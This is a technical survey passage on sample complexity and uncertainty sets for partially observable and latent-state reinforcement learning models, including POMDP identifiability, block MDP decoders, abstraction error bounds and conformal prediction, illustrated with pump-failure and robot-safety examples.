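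Taking actions doesn't necessarily reveal the probabilities of moving between hidden states. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs with three states and three actions that give the same observations under any sequence of actions. From the one recognisable state, an action leads to the two look-alike states with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 in one model, and about 0.53 and 0.07 in the other. The paper's learning method recovers the total probability of each group of look-alike states, and the example shows that no method can always do better. The paper also tests expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit hidden models. It consistently converged to models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong hidden probabilities, so good predictions are no evidence that those probabilities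 are right.

A sensor that responds differently to each state can resolve the ambiguity. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) shows that the distribution of three consecutive observations then determines the whole model, except for which state has which label. The number of states must be known, the transition matrix must be invertible, and no state's observation distribution can be a weighted sum of the others. An imperfect crack test at every step would therefore be enough for the pump, even if nobody knew the test's accuracy. An engineer would still have to say which hidden state is the crack.

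Identifiable parameters can still take a lot of data to estimate. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) constructs POMDPs in which every state has its own observation distribution, yet estimating the transition probabilities takes a number of observations exponential in the number of states.

### A combination lock with hidden states

Finding a good policy can take just as much data when the observations reveal too little about the state. In the combination lock with two actions, 50 steps and visible states, an explorer that remembers its attempts needs at most 51 runs. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) gave the original exponential lower bound for hidden states, and *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version.

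As in the visible lock, only one action is correct at each step. Here, any mistake moves the system from a good state to a bad one for the rest of the run. Both states produce the same observation until the last step, when the good state gives a reward of 1. A failed run therefore rules out one sequence of actions without showing where the mistake was. There are A^(H−1) sequences, and a learner that has tried n of them has found the right one with probability n/A^(H−1). With two actions (A = 2) and 50 steps (H = 50), the learner needs 2.8 × 10^14 runs for an even chance of success.

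Observations that vary from step to step can be equally useless. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, prove the same bound for a case with two good states, two bad states and two observations. The observation can then differ between the two good states without revealing whether a state is good or bad.

If the lock's correct sequence causes an accident instead of a reward, an upper bound on the accident probability over all policies stays at 1 until someone has tried nearly every sequence. Checking one given policy by simulation takes no more runs than before, because only the accident itself has to be visible.

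### Too few samples or too little computing time

More computing power doesn't help with the lock, because the data contain no information about the untried sequences. In other models with hidden states, a small amount of data determines the answer, but computing it takes too long.

Learning parity with noise is the standard example. Someone chooses a secret subset of the positions in a 100-bit string. Each training example consists of 100 random bits and a label for the parity of the bits in that subset, which is whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The label is wrong 10% of the time. The parity of the secret subset matches about 90% of the labels, and the parity of any other subset matches about 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 924 examples are enough to identify the secret subset with 99% confidence. But a direct search has to test 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, and researchers conjecture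 that no method solves the problem in polynomial time.

A hidden Markov model can generate these examples with about 200 states, which record the position in the list of bits and the parity so far. Mossel and Roch used this connection in 2005 to prove that estimating hidden Markov models is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, as Jin and colleagues recount. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is also hard, even when every probability is known. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

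A polynomial bound on samples for a POMDP is therefore often a statement about data alone. The methods behind it may take exponential time.

### Observations that reveal the state weakly

Liu and colleagues rule out the lock by requiring that different mixtures of states produce noticeably different observations. The observation probabilities form a matrix with one column per state, and its smallest singular value, α, measures how much of a difference between two mixtures shows up in the observations. With two states, α is 0.1 for a test that is right 55% of the time in either state, and 1 for a test that is always right.

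The number of runs then grows polynomially with S, A, O, H and 1/α. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a factor of 1/(α²ε²) is necessary, under a slightly different definition of α. If a wrong action changes the probability of a hidden state by ε, it changes the probability of a reading by only about αε, and detecting that takes on the order of 1/(αε)² runs. The proof also spreads the change over O nearly equally likely readings. The learner doesn't know which readings become more common, so it needs √O times as many runs.

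With many components, α can be tiny even if each monitor is good. Suppose each of the 20 machines in the ring has its own monitor, and the monitors err independently. If each is right 95% of the time, α is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and 1/α² is about 68. If each is right 75% of the time, α is 0.5^20 and 1/α² is about a trillion. The general bounds don't use the ring's structure, so a method designed for it might need less data.

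If there are more states than observations, one reading can't distinguish all mixtures of states. For this case, Liu and colleagues assume that the next m readings can distinguish them under suitable actions, and prove that a factor of A^(m−1) is unavoidable. The actions that reveal the state may also earn little reward. Chen and colleagues use this to show that the reward lost over T runs must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas it can grow as √T if every reading is informative. A log of normal operation may contain none of the revealing actions.

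### A condition that also limits computing time

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses a similar condition called observability. For any two beliefs, the L1 distance between the resulting observation distributions must be at least γ times the L1 distance between the beliefs. Liu and colleagues show that α and γ agree up to factors of order √S and √O.

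Under this condition, new readings gradually make old ones irrelevant. The last L actions and observations then determine the belief almost as well as the whole history, so the learner can treat each such window as a state of an ordinary MDP. Its time and sample size are both (OA)^(CL), where C is a constant and

$$L=\min\left\{\frac{\ln(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^4},\ \frac{\ln^2(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^2}\right\}.$$

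This growth is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent rises only with the logarithm of the system's size. For 10 states, 10 observations, 50 steps and ε = 0.05, a γ of 0.5 gives a window of 195 steps, longer than the run. A γ of 0.9 shortens the window to 18 steps, but with two actions there are 2.6 × 10^23 possible windows of that length.

Golowich and colleagues cite a result that planning under this condition can't run in polynomial time, even for a known model, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Their paper leaves open whether a learner could keep the quasi-polynomial running time and use only polynomially many samples.

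### States revealed afterwards

Some systems hide the state only while they are running. In a data centre, a job's duration is unknown when the job is scheduled but known once it finishes. A robot that will rely on a cheap camera can train under a motion-capture system. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that see every hidden state at the end of each run.

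The learner can again estimate the transition table by counting, and the sample size no longer depends on α or γ. The learner must also estimate a table of observation probabilities with S rows and O entries in each, which adds on the order of SO/ε² samples. Lee and colleagues prove that this term is necessary. This condition is the most useful one for a verifier because it allows L1 balls around the true hidden transition rows. The earlier requirements on coverage still apply.

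Observing the state even partially helps. If engineers open pumps that are still running after five steps, they will find cracks in 31% of them under the slow-crack model and 62% under the fast-crack model. Opening about 100 pumps is enough to tell the models apart with 99% confidence, which is impossible using only logs of readings.

### A short memory

One camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, while two images show both. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the last m observations, with the actions between them, determine the state exactly. Each window of observations and actions then serves as a state of an ordinary MDP, as it does under observability, but without approximation error.

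The earlier formulas for flat tables apply directly. There are up to O^m A^(m−1) windows, and each window and action can lead to at most O new windows, since only the latest observation is uncertain. With 20 possible observations, two actions and m = 2, learning every row to within an L1 error of 0.1 with 99% confidence takes 8.3 million samples. Raising m to 5 increases this to 7.6 × 10^11. Some exponential growth in m is unavoidable, because a short combination lock satisfies the assumption and requires order A^m/ε² runs.

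The table compares the conditions for finding a near-optimal policy. It leaves out logarithms and factors of H. The upper bounds in the first two rows assume that O is at least SA.

| Condition | Parameter | Enough runs | Necessary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each observation is weakly revealing | α | S²OA/(α²ε²) | S√O·A/(α²ε²) |
| The next m observations are (m ≥ 2) | α, m | S²OA^m/(α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)√O·A^(m−1)/(α²ε²) |
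| States revealed after each run | none | (SO + SA)/ε² | SO/ε² |
| The last m observations fix the state | m | O^m A^m/ε² | A^m/ε² |

### Visible failures and hidden ones

The revealing and observability results bound a policy's loss when its reward depends on the observations. They can cover an alarm or a stopped pump, but not a crack that no reading shows.

The pump satisfies the two-step revealing condition. A sound pump never stops at the next step and a cracked one sometimes does, so the next two readings distinguish the two states. A learner can therefore find a policy that keeps stops rare, although the data do not determine the probability of a crack. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* proves more generally that models with different hidden transitions can produce identical data, even if the readings over several steps distinguish all mixtures of states.

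A revealing sensor at every step isn't always enough either. Suppose each pump is tested once before it leaves service, and 26% of the tests are positive. If the test is right 90% of the time, 20% of the pumps are cracked. If it is right 80% of the time, 10% are. α is large in both cases, and you can't tell from the test results which is true. Jin and colleagues state that their condition, a positive α at every step, is not enough to recover the model's probabilities.

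The engineer can fix this by calibrating the test on pumps whose condition is known. If it detects a crack with probability q and gives a false alarm with probability f, and a fraction r of tests are positive, the share of cracked pumps is

$$\frac{r-f}{q-f}.$$

Any error in r is divided by q − f, which corresponds to α. Estimating the share to within 0.01 takes about 41,000 tests if each is right 90% of the time, and 2.6 million if each is right 55% of the time. This method certifies the hidden condition at one moment under one policy without a model of the transitions, but errors in q and f add to the uncertainty.

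### Uncertainty sets for hidden models

The method of Liu and colleagues does build a valid uncertainty set over complete hidden models. It keeps every model θ that explains the recorded runs τ_i nearly as well as the best one:

$$\sum_i \ln P_\theta(\tau_i)\ \ge\ \max_{\theta'}\sum_i \ln P_{\theta'}(\tau_i)-\beta.$$

If β is of order H(S²A + SO), times logarithmic factors, the set contains the true model with the chosen probability. As runs accumulate, the models in the set give increasingly similar probabilities for observable events under the policies that produced the data, but they can still differ on hidden events however many runs there are. The two pump models always have the same likelihood, so the set contains both or neither. Finding the worst model in the set is also impractical, since a direct search takes time exponential in H(S²A + SO).

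Credal sets for individual hidden rows require more information. *Data-driven distributionally robust control of partially observable jump linear systems* (2021) studies systems that switch at random between several linear laws, called modes. It builds an L1 ball for each mode by counting the mode switches, so it needs a record of them, which it obtains with an algorithm.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) points out that most robust planners for POMDPs take the uncertainty set as given. In the epidemic-control example of *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019), the analyst varies the size of the set by hand from 0.03 to 0.09. With a larger set, the policy orders an inspection at a lower suspected risk of an epidemic. A certificate needs a size derived from data, and in a POMDP those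 data must either include the hidden states or come from a calibrated sensor that satisfies the conditions for identifying them.

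## Learn a small state space from rich observations

A hidden state is much easier to handle if every observation determines it. For example, a photograph of the pump may show clearly whether it is healthy, worn or broken, even though nobody has labelled the photographs. The analyst then has to learn a decoder, a function that maps each photograph to the pump's state.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named this case the block MDP. It has S latent states, which nobody observes, and a possibly infinite number of observations. In latent state s, the system produces observation x with probability q(x | s), and no observation can come from two different latent states. The observations therefore fall into S separate blocks, and the true decoder f maps each one to its block. The observations themselves form an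 ordinary MDP:

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=p\big(f(x')\mid f(x),a\big)\,q\big(x'\mid f(x')\big).$$

A transition table indexed by image would be useless for this MDP, because a camera with 100 × 100 black-and-white pixels has 2^10,000 possible images and will hardly ever take the same one twice. If the decoder from images to latent states were known, the analyst could count transitions between latent states instead. With three latent states and two actions, 9,828 samples would be enough to learn every row of the latent transition table to within an L1 error of 0.1 with 99% confidence.

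### Recognise a state by its past

Du and colleagues' algorithm learns the decoder one time step at a time. When it reaches step h, it already has a decoder for step h − 1 and a set of policies that reach each latent state there. It then does the following:

1. It runs one of these policies at random, takes a random action, and records the decoded state, the action and the next image.
2. By least squares, it fits a function that predicts the previous state and action from the next image.
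3. It groups images with similar predictions and treats each group as a latent state.
4. It counts transitions between decoded states and uses the resulting table to compute a policy for reaching each new state.

The second step works because the best prediction is the probability of each previous state and action given the image, and this depends on the image only through its latent state. If ν(s, a) is the share of the data that starts from state s and action a, Bayes' rule gives

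$$b(s,a\mid s')\propto \nu(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

with the values for each s′ scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the pump was healthy or worn at the previous step, the engineer either ran it or serviced it, and the transition probabilities are as follows:

| Previous state and action | Healthy next | Worn next | Broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, run | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Healthy, serviced | 1 | 0 | 0 |
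| Worn, run | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Worn, serviced | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common in the data, the ideal prediction is (0.27, 0.38, 0, 0.35) for an image of a healthy pump, (0.18, 0, 0.73, 0.09) for a worn one and (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0) for a broken one. The L1 distance from the healthy prediction to each of the others is about 1.5, but the worn and broken predictions are only 0.30 apart. With limited data, the algorithm is therefore most likely to confuse worn pumps with broken ones, which is the worst mistake for a safety case.

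Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on combination locks with three latent states and four actions per step. It received only observations padded with random noise, while a standard Q-learning program was given the true states. Q-learning, which explored by taking random actions, could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 runs. The algorithm did far better, and one experiment on a 50-step lock took it less than ten minutes on a laptop.

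### The size of the decoder class

The guarantee needs two assumptions. The ideal predictions for different latent states must be at least some distance κ apart, and the class of functions used in the regression must contain the ideal one. If G is the number of functions in the class, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{S^4A^4H\ln G}{\varepsilon\,\mu^3\kappa^2}+\frac{S^2AH^2}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

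runs for each step, up to logarithms and a smaller term. Here S is the number of latent states at any one step, and μ is the best achievable probability of reaching the hardest one. The algorithm then has, for every latent state, a policy that reaches it with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of possible images does not appear.

The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the class size because the chance that a bad function fits n samples well by luck shrinks exponentially with n. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^320,000 functions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 222,000. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, note that with |Φ| candidate decoders, a mean squared prediction error of order (S + ln(|Φ|/δ))/n is always achievable if computing time doesn't matter. For this network, about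 22 million images would reduce the error to 0.01, ignoring constants.

The full bound is far too pessimistic for budgeting. It holds only if ε is below about μ³κ/(S⁴A³H). For the pump with 50 steps, μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.3, this limit is 9 × 10^-9, and the second term alone is 5 × 10^21 runs per step. If transitions are deterministic, the total falls to order S²A²H ln G, or about 400 million runs with the same network.

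Some dependence on the decoder class is unavoidable. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes a lock whose decoder class is so large that ln |Φ| grows exponentially with the horizon. Nearly every image is new to the learner, and earlier images don't help it decode the next one. The problem remains intractable even if the learner can start runs in the middle, from a random latent state.

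### When nothing is known about the decoder

If the analyst has no idea which observations belong together, the class Φ must contain every way of assigning n possible observations to S latent states, so ln |Φ| is n ln S. Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* that the standard bounds are then no better than those for a flat table. They show that the learner can still save data by using the block structure directly.

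Their method counts transitions between observations, finds a first grouping from the main patterns in these counts, and then repeatedly moves each observation to the group that best explains its transitions. With T runs of H steps, each observation appears about TH/n times. They prove that any reasonable method misclassifies at least about

$$n\,e^{-I\cdot TH/n}$$

observations, where I measures how much evidence each appearance provides. For a million possible observations and I = 0.1, getting the misclassified share down to 1% takes at least 46 million transitions, and classifying every observation correctly takes about 138 million.

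The log must include the actions. In one of their test systems with two latent states, one action tends to keep the state, another tends to switch it, and the third makes both next states equally likely. Averaged over the three actions, both next states are equally likely whatever the current state is, so a log without the actions would contain no information about the blocks.

Jedra and colleagues then derive how much data planning needs. Here ε is the average loss per step. For one known reward, any method needs at least order

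$$n\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. The first term is the cost of recovering the blocks. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε because the misclassified share falls exponentially as data accumulate. The second term is the cost of planning in the small latent table. If the same data must serve every reward, the bound becomes n/ε². A reward can depend on the image itself, so the learner has to know how often each latent state produces each image, and this takes far more data than learning the transitions.

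For a million observations, three latent states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the rates give these numbers of transitions, ignoring constants:

| Target | Flat table | Block structure |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^6 |
| Every reward | 10^16 | 10^10 |

Their method matches the lower bounds in n and ε, up to logarithmic factors. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same kind of clustering in a learner that plans while it collects data.

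These savings depend on strong assumptions. Every latent state must produce a fixed share of the possible observations, with no observation much rarer than the others in its block. The main proofs also require every latent state to be reachable from every other in a single step under every action. This requirement excludes combination locks and makes random actions enough to explore the system. Jedra and colleagues discuss relaxing the single-step requirement, but the system must still be able to return to every state, so the theory doesn't cover permanent failures.

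Certifying a property of latent states can therefore take far less data than certifying a property of images. In Jedra and colleagues' upper bounds, the L1 error of a latent row is of order √(S³A² ln(nSA)/(TH)), plus a term for misclassified observations. In the same example, about 17 million transitions reduce the first term to 0.01, while learning the distribution of images in each latent state to the same accuracy takes about 30 billion. Certifying that the pump will not break within 50 steps requires only the latent rows. Certifying that the camera will never show any image from a list also requires the image distributions if the list may be chosen after the data are collected.

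### Add the decoder's errors to the set

A credal set built from decoded states covers the transitions between those decoded states, which can differ from the true latent transitions. Suppose the decoder misreads a fraction e of the images that follow a given state and action. This shifts the observed row of transition probabilities by an L1 distance of at most 2e. If a fraction e′ of the transitions recorded for that row really started in another state, the row shifts by up to 2e′ more. An L1 ball of radius d around the decoded frequencies has to grow to radius d + 2e + 2e′ to remain valid.

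For rare states, e′ can be large even if the decoder is good. If 1% of pumps are worn, 99% are healthy, and the decoder misreads 1% of each group, half of the pumps it labels as worn are healthy.

More transitions reduce d but not e or e′. If both fractions are 0.001 in every row, the swap argument allows an error of up to 0.1 in the failure probability over 50 steps. A controller that uses the decoder will also sometimes take the action meant for a different state, which can add as much as 0.05 to that error. Measuring e requires images whose true state is known. If the decoder makes no mistakes on 4,603 random images of one latent state, the analyst can be 99% confident that it misreads fewer than one in a thousand images of that state.

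### A wrong merge can hide an unsafe state

Adding the decoder's error to the radius does not help much if the decoder has merged two states. Suppose it gives worn and cracked pumps the same label. A worn pump breaks with probability 0.02 per step and a cracked one with probability 0.5. If 5% of the pumps with that label in the log are cracked, pumps with that label appear to break with probability 0.044. After 10,000 observations, the 99% Hoeffding interval runs from 0.028 to 0.060, so it contains neither true probability. If a new policy services pumps less often, half of the pumps with that label might end up cracked, and they would then break with an average probability of 0.26, more than four times the interval's upper limit. Collecting more data under the old policy would only narrow the interval around 0.044.

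Du and colleagues' regression can cause such a merge because it uses only the past. If the ratio between the probabilities of reaching two states is the same for every previous state and action, the regression's ideal predictions for the two are identical, even if one of them is about to fail. Assuming κ is positive rules this out, but clearly separated clusters don't prove that κ is positive, since a merged pair looks like a single cluster.

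Jedra and colleagues' method also uses what happens next. It fails to separate two states only if they have identical outgoing transition probabilities and the ratio between the probabilities of reaching them is the same for every previous state and action. Merging such states does not affect predictions of what follows, but it hides a violation if only one of them is in the bad set. This could happen if a pump may not run above a certain temperature but the heat has no effect on later transitions. The analyst should therefore label bad states separately instead of relying on the clustering to find them.

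### Bound the error of a learned abstraction

An alternative is to accept an inexact small model and measure how far it is from the real system. Bisimulation is the standard for an exact match. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and every action takes them to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. A bisimulation distance extends this to states that are almost alike by measuring how differently they behave.

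Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train a neural network to map continuous states to a finite set of latent states, together with a transition model and a simplified policy. A model checker can then analyse the latent model. Let L be the average total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next latent state and its true distribution, over the states that the policy visits in the long run. For a discounted probability of reaching a set of states, the average difference between the real system and the latent model is at most

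$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

If two real states have the same latent state, this probability differs between them by at most the same quantity multiplied by (1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the long-run shares of time spent in each. If the policy visits one of them only once in a thousand steps, the bound is at least a thousand times that quantity. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, where a wrong merge is also most likely to go unnoticed.

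The bounds assume that the system keeps returning to all its states in stable proportions, which it does if it restarts after each run. They also assume that the latent state preserves the safety labels, which the encoder ensures by reserving some bits of each latent state for them. The encoder therefore cannot merge a failed state with a safe one, but it can still merge two safe states when only one of them is about to fail. The guarantee covers only the simplified policy, not the neural network policy it was derived from.

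Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by averaging 1 minus the probability the model gave to each observed next latent state. They give a sample size of ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, or 29,958 for ε = δ = 0.01. This is Hoeffding's formula, which requires independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so a system that moves slowly between regions needs more steps.

The average can also be much larger than L, because it includes the system's own randomness. For a pump that is healthy, worn or broken at the next step with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a perfect model has L = 0, but the average is 0.46.

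In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez improve the training and report this estimate for five standard control tasks. The last column applies the bound with their discount factor of 0.99:

| Task | Latent states | Estimated upper bound on L | Bound on the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 |
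| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 |

A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so none of these bounds is informative. The latent models gave discounted failure probabilities between 0 and 0.07, but the bounds do not show that the real values are close to these. A bound of 0.05 would require L to be about 0.0005. The tasks are also simple, with states of two to eight numbers instead of images.

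Training can also produce bad merges. In the 2021 experiments on CartPole, an encoder trained on uniformly sampled past data collapsed to two latent states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by prioritizing transitions whose latent state had rarely come up, and the 2023 method avoids the collapse without such measures. It also drops an earlier assumption that the bits of the next latent state are independent. In their example, a system moves to either a goal or an unsafe state, each with probability 1/2. A model with independent bits gives probability 1/4 to a next state that is both the goal and unsafe.

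Errors measured under one policy are a poor guide to errors under another. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the data do not include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes updating the error bounds as new data arrive and marking such routes as uncertified until then.

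### When results for visible states carry over

When a small table of latent states is observed through a camera, the extra data needed grows only polynomially in ln |Φ|. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same does not hold for most other models that are easy to learn when the states are visible, even if the learner knows the latent dynamics exactly.

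Their counterexample has N binary trees, each with N leaves. Each run starts at the root of a random tree, and the learner earns a reward only by reaching the leaf whose number matches the tree's. The learner sees the tree's number shifted by an unknown constant. If the learner could see the states directly, it would need no data. Instead, it can test only one possible value of the constant per run, so with 1,000 trees it takes about 500 runs on average to find the right value, although ln |Φ| is only 6.9.

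Some models, including linear mixtures, lose their guarantee in this way, but low-rank models keep theirs. So does any system where, for some fixed distribution over latent states and a moderate C, no transition makes a next state more than C times as likely as that distribution does. Such a system needs a number of samples polynomial in C, A, H and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate models and decoders. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether the number of extra samples needed because of the camera stays polynomial when latent states are defined by bisimulation.

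The difficulty disappears if the learner sees the true latent states after each run. Learning the decoder is then ordinary classification, and any algorithm for visible states can run on the decoder's output. Amortila and colleagues prove that with M rounds of K runs each, using the decoder adds at most order KH ln |Φ|/M to the algorithm's expected loss, up to logarithmic factors.

### Exploration can be harder than prediction

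Even if a moderate number of samples is enough, finding the decoder can take too long. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) constructs block MDPs in which exploring all latent states takes much more computing time than predicting a label from an image. The proof assumes that a version of learning parity with noise is hard. Good predictions on recorded images therefore don't show that a learner can efficiently find the states missing from the record.

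Rohatgi and Foster show that, under a mild condition on the decoder class, being able to predict a label from a pair of images, when the label depends on both latent states, is necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration. If the learner can return to any image it has already seen and try another action from there, predicting from single images is enough. For low-rank models, they give cryptographic evidence that predicting from single images is not enough, even with such resets.

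Predicting from single images is also enough if the latent states are visible during training (*To Distill or Decide?*, 2025) and the training data cover them. Recording the true states in a test rig therefore helps a verifier by making the decoder easier to learn and by supplying the labelled images needed to measure the decoder's errors.

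## Put an uncertainty set around a neural network world model

In most neural world models, an encoder turns each camera image into a vector of real numbers, and a network predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. These latent states do not form a finite list and, like raw images, hardly ever repeat, so the analyst cannot count how often one state leads to another. The analyst therefore has to assume some connection between the states in the data and the states that fall between them. Errors in the encoder and any decoder add to the uncertainty.

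### What smoothness buys

One of the weakest useful assumptions is that nearby states behave alike. Suppose the states fill a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, and moving a state by some distance changes the probability of a dangerous transition by at most that distance. This is a Lipschitz condition. If we divide the cube into cells of side ε, the probability varies by about ε within a cell, so we can pool the samples there. About 1/ε² of them estimate it to within roughly ε. There are 1/ε^d cells, so the total is of order

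$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}}=\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}.$$

For ε = 0.1, that is 10^4 samples in 2 dimensions and 10^12 in 10 dimensions. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses a 32-dimensional latent space to predict whether a racing car will stay on its track. In 32 dimensions, the number of samples is 10^34.

No learner can avoid this growth, because the true probability could have a small bump or dip in each cell, and samples from one cell give no information about the others. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Shah and Xie, 2018) proves a lower bound of this order for every learner and every way of choosing actions. The bound applies to estimating the optimal Q-function, the best achievable discounted reward after each action in each state, with error below ε in every state. The paper assumes a bounded state space, finitely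 many actions, bounded rewards, and Lipschitz conditions on the rewards and the transition densities. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) gives a method that needs order (ε(1 − γ))^−(d+2) samples, which matches the lower bound in ε. Ordinary regression on independent samples has the same rate.

The constants can be large. A bump of height 0.1 that satisfies the Lipschitz condition needs a cell 0.2 wide, and 10 million such cells fit in ten dimensions instead of 10 billion. The lower-bound argument then gives about 10^9 samples, a thousand times fewer than the formula gives.

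A neural network may learn from much less data if its architecture suits the true dynamics, but a certificate would have to assume that it does. Zhao and Lai point out that if a parametric model cannot represent the true function, some error may remain however much data it gets. Even if the model can represent the function, the maximum-likelihood bound used for low-rank models requires too many samples to be useful. For a network with 10 million 32-bit weights, the bound requires 4.4 × 10^12 samples for an average squared error of 0.0001. Equations with a few physical parameters leave far fewer unknowns, provided the equations are right.

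### Uncertainty estimates from the networks

An ensemble is a group of networks with different random starting weights and the same training data. The networks usually agree where they had data and disagree elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over weights instead of a handful of networks. Neither guarantees coverage without further assumptions, because the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, and Bayesian intervals can be inaccurate if the prior or the approximations are poor.

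World models are prone to making confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car with two danger zones, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the model simulated driving into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Checking only the predicted state can miss this error, because the state looks normal. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a safety filter based on such a check recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while a filter that measured how much an ensemble's predictions differed for each state and action recognised 95%.

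Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, take the highest and lowest outputs of an ensemble as bounds on a system's performance from each starting state. They sample where the two are furthest apart, and then use a verification program to find the lowest bound over the regions they have explored. Their guarantee covers a credal set of distributions over starting states,

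$$(1-\kappa)P+\kappa Q,$$

where P is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions, Q is arbitrary and κ is chosen by the user. With κ = 0.05, an event that never happens under P can still have a probability of 5%. The guarantee states that performance exceeds some threshold with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, and the threshold includes a safety margin proportional to λ. Going from 90% to 99.9% therefore makes the margin a hundred times larger.

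A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a standard deviation at every point. If the analyst knows a bound on how rough the true function is, these predictions give an error bound much like the ellipsoid for linear models. However, the analyst rarely knows a bound on the roughness. Dutta and colleagues also note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to systems with ten or more dimensions.

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts so that events forecast at 90% happen about 90% of the time. For one network that predicted whether a pole would stay balanced 30 steps ahead, Mao and colleagues used it to reduce the average gap between forecast and observed frequency from 0.74 to 0.006. But calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a forecaster that gives every pump the fleet's average failure rate is perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts don't distinguish worn pumps from sound ones.

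### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a valid set around the predictions of any model, good or bad. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a robot should switch to a fallback controller. The standard procedure, applied here to whole runs, has four steps:

1. Set aside n runs that played no part in training.
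2. Give each run a score that is high when the prediction was bad, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the allowed miss rate.
4. For a new run, the set contains every outcome whose score would be at most q.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

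Coverage of 1 − α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs. For 99.9% coverage, that is 999 runs, and q is the largest of their scores. With 998 runs, k would still be 999, but there would be no 999th score, so only an unlimited set would be valid. The minimum doesn't depend on the dimension, so it is the same for two coordinates and for a million pixels.

This 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. With 999 runs, there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 99.7%. To be 99% confident that coverage is at least 99.9%, the analyst needs 4,603 runs. Plain simulation takes the same number to certify a failure rate below one in a thousand at that confidence, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the data needed for one fixed policy. It does produce a set that a planner can use to keep its distance from danger.

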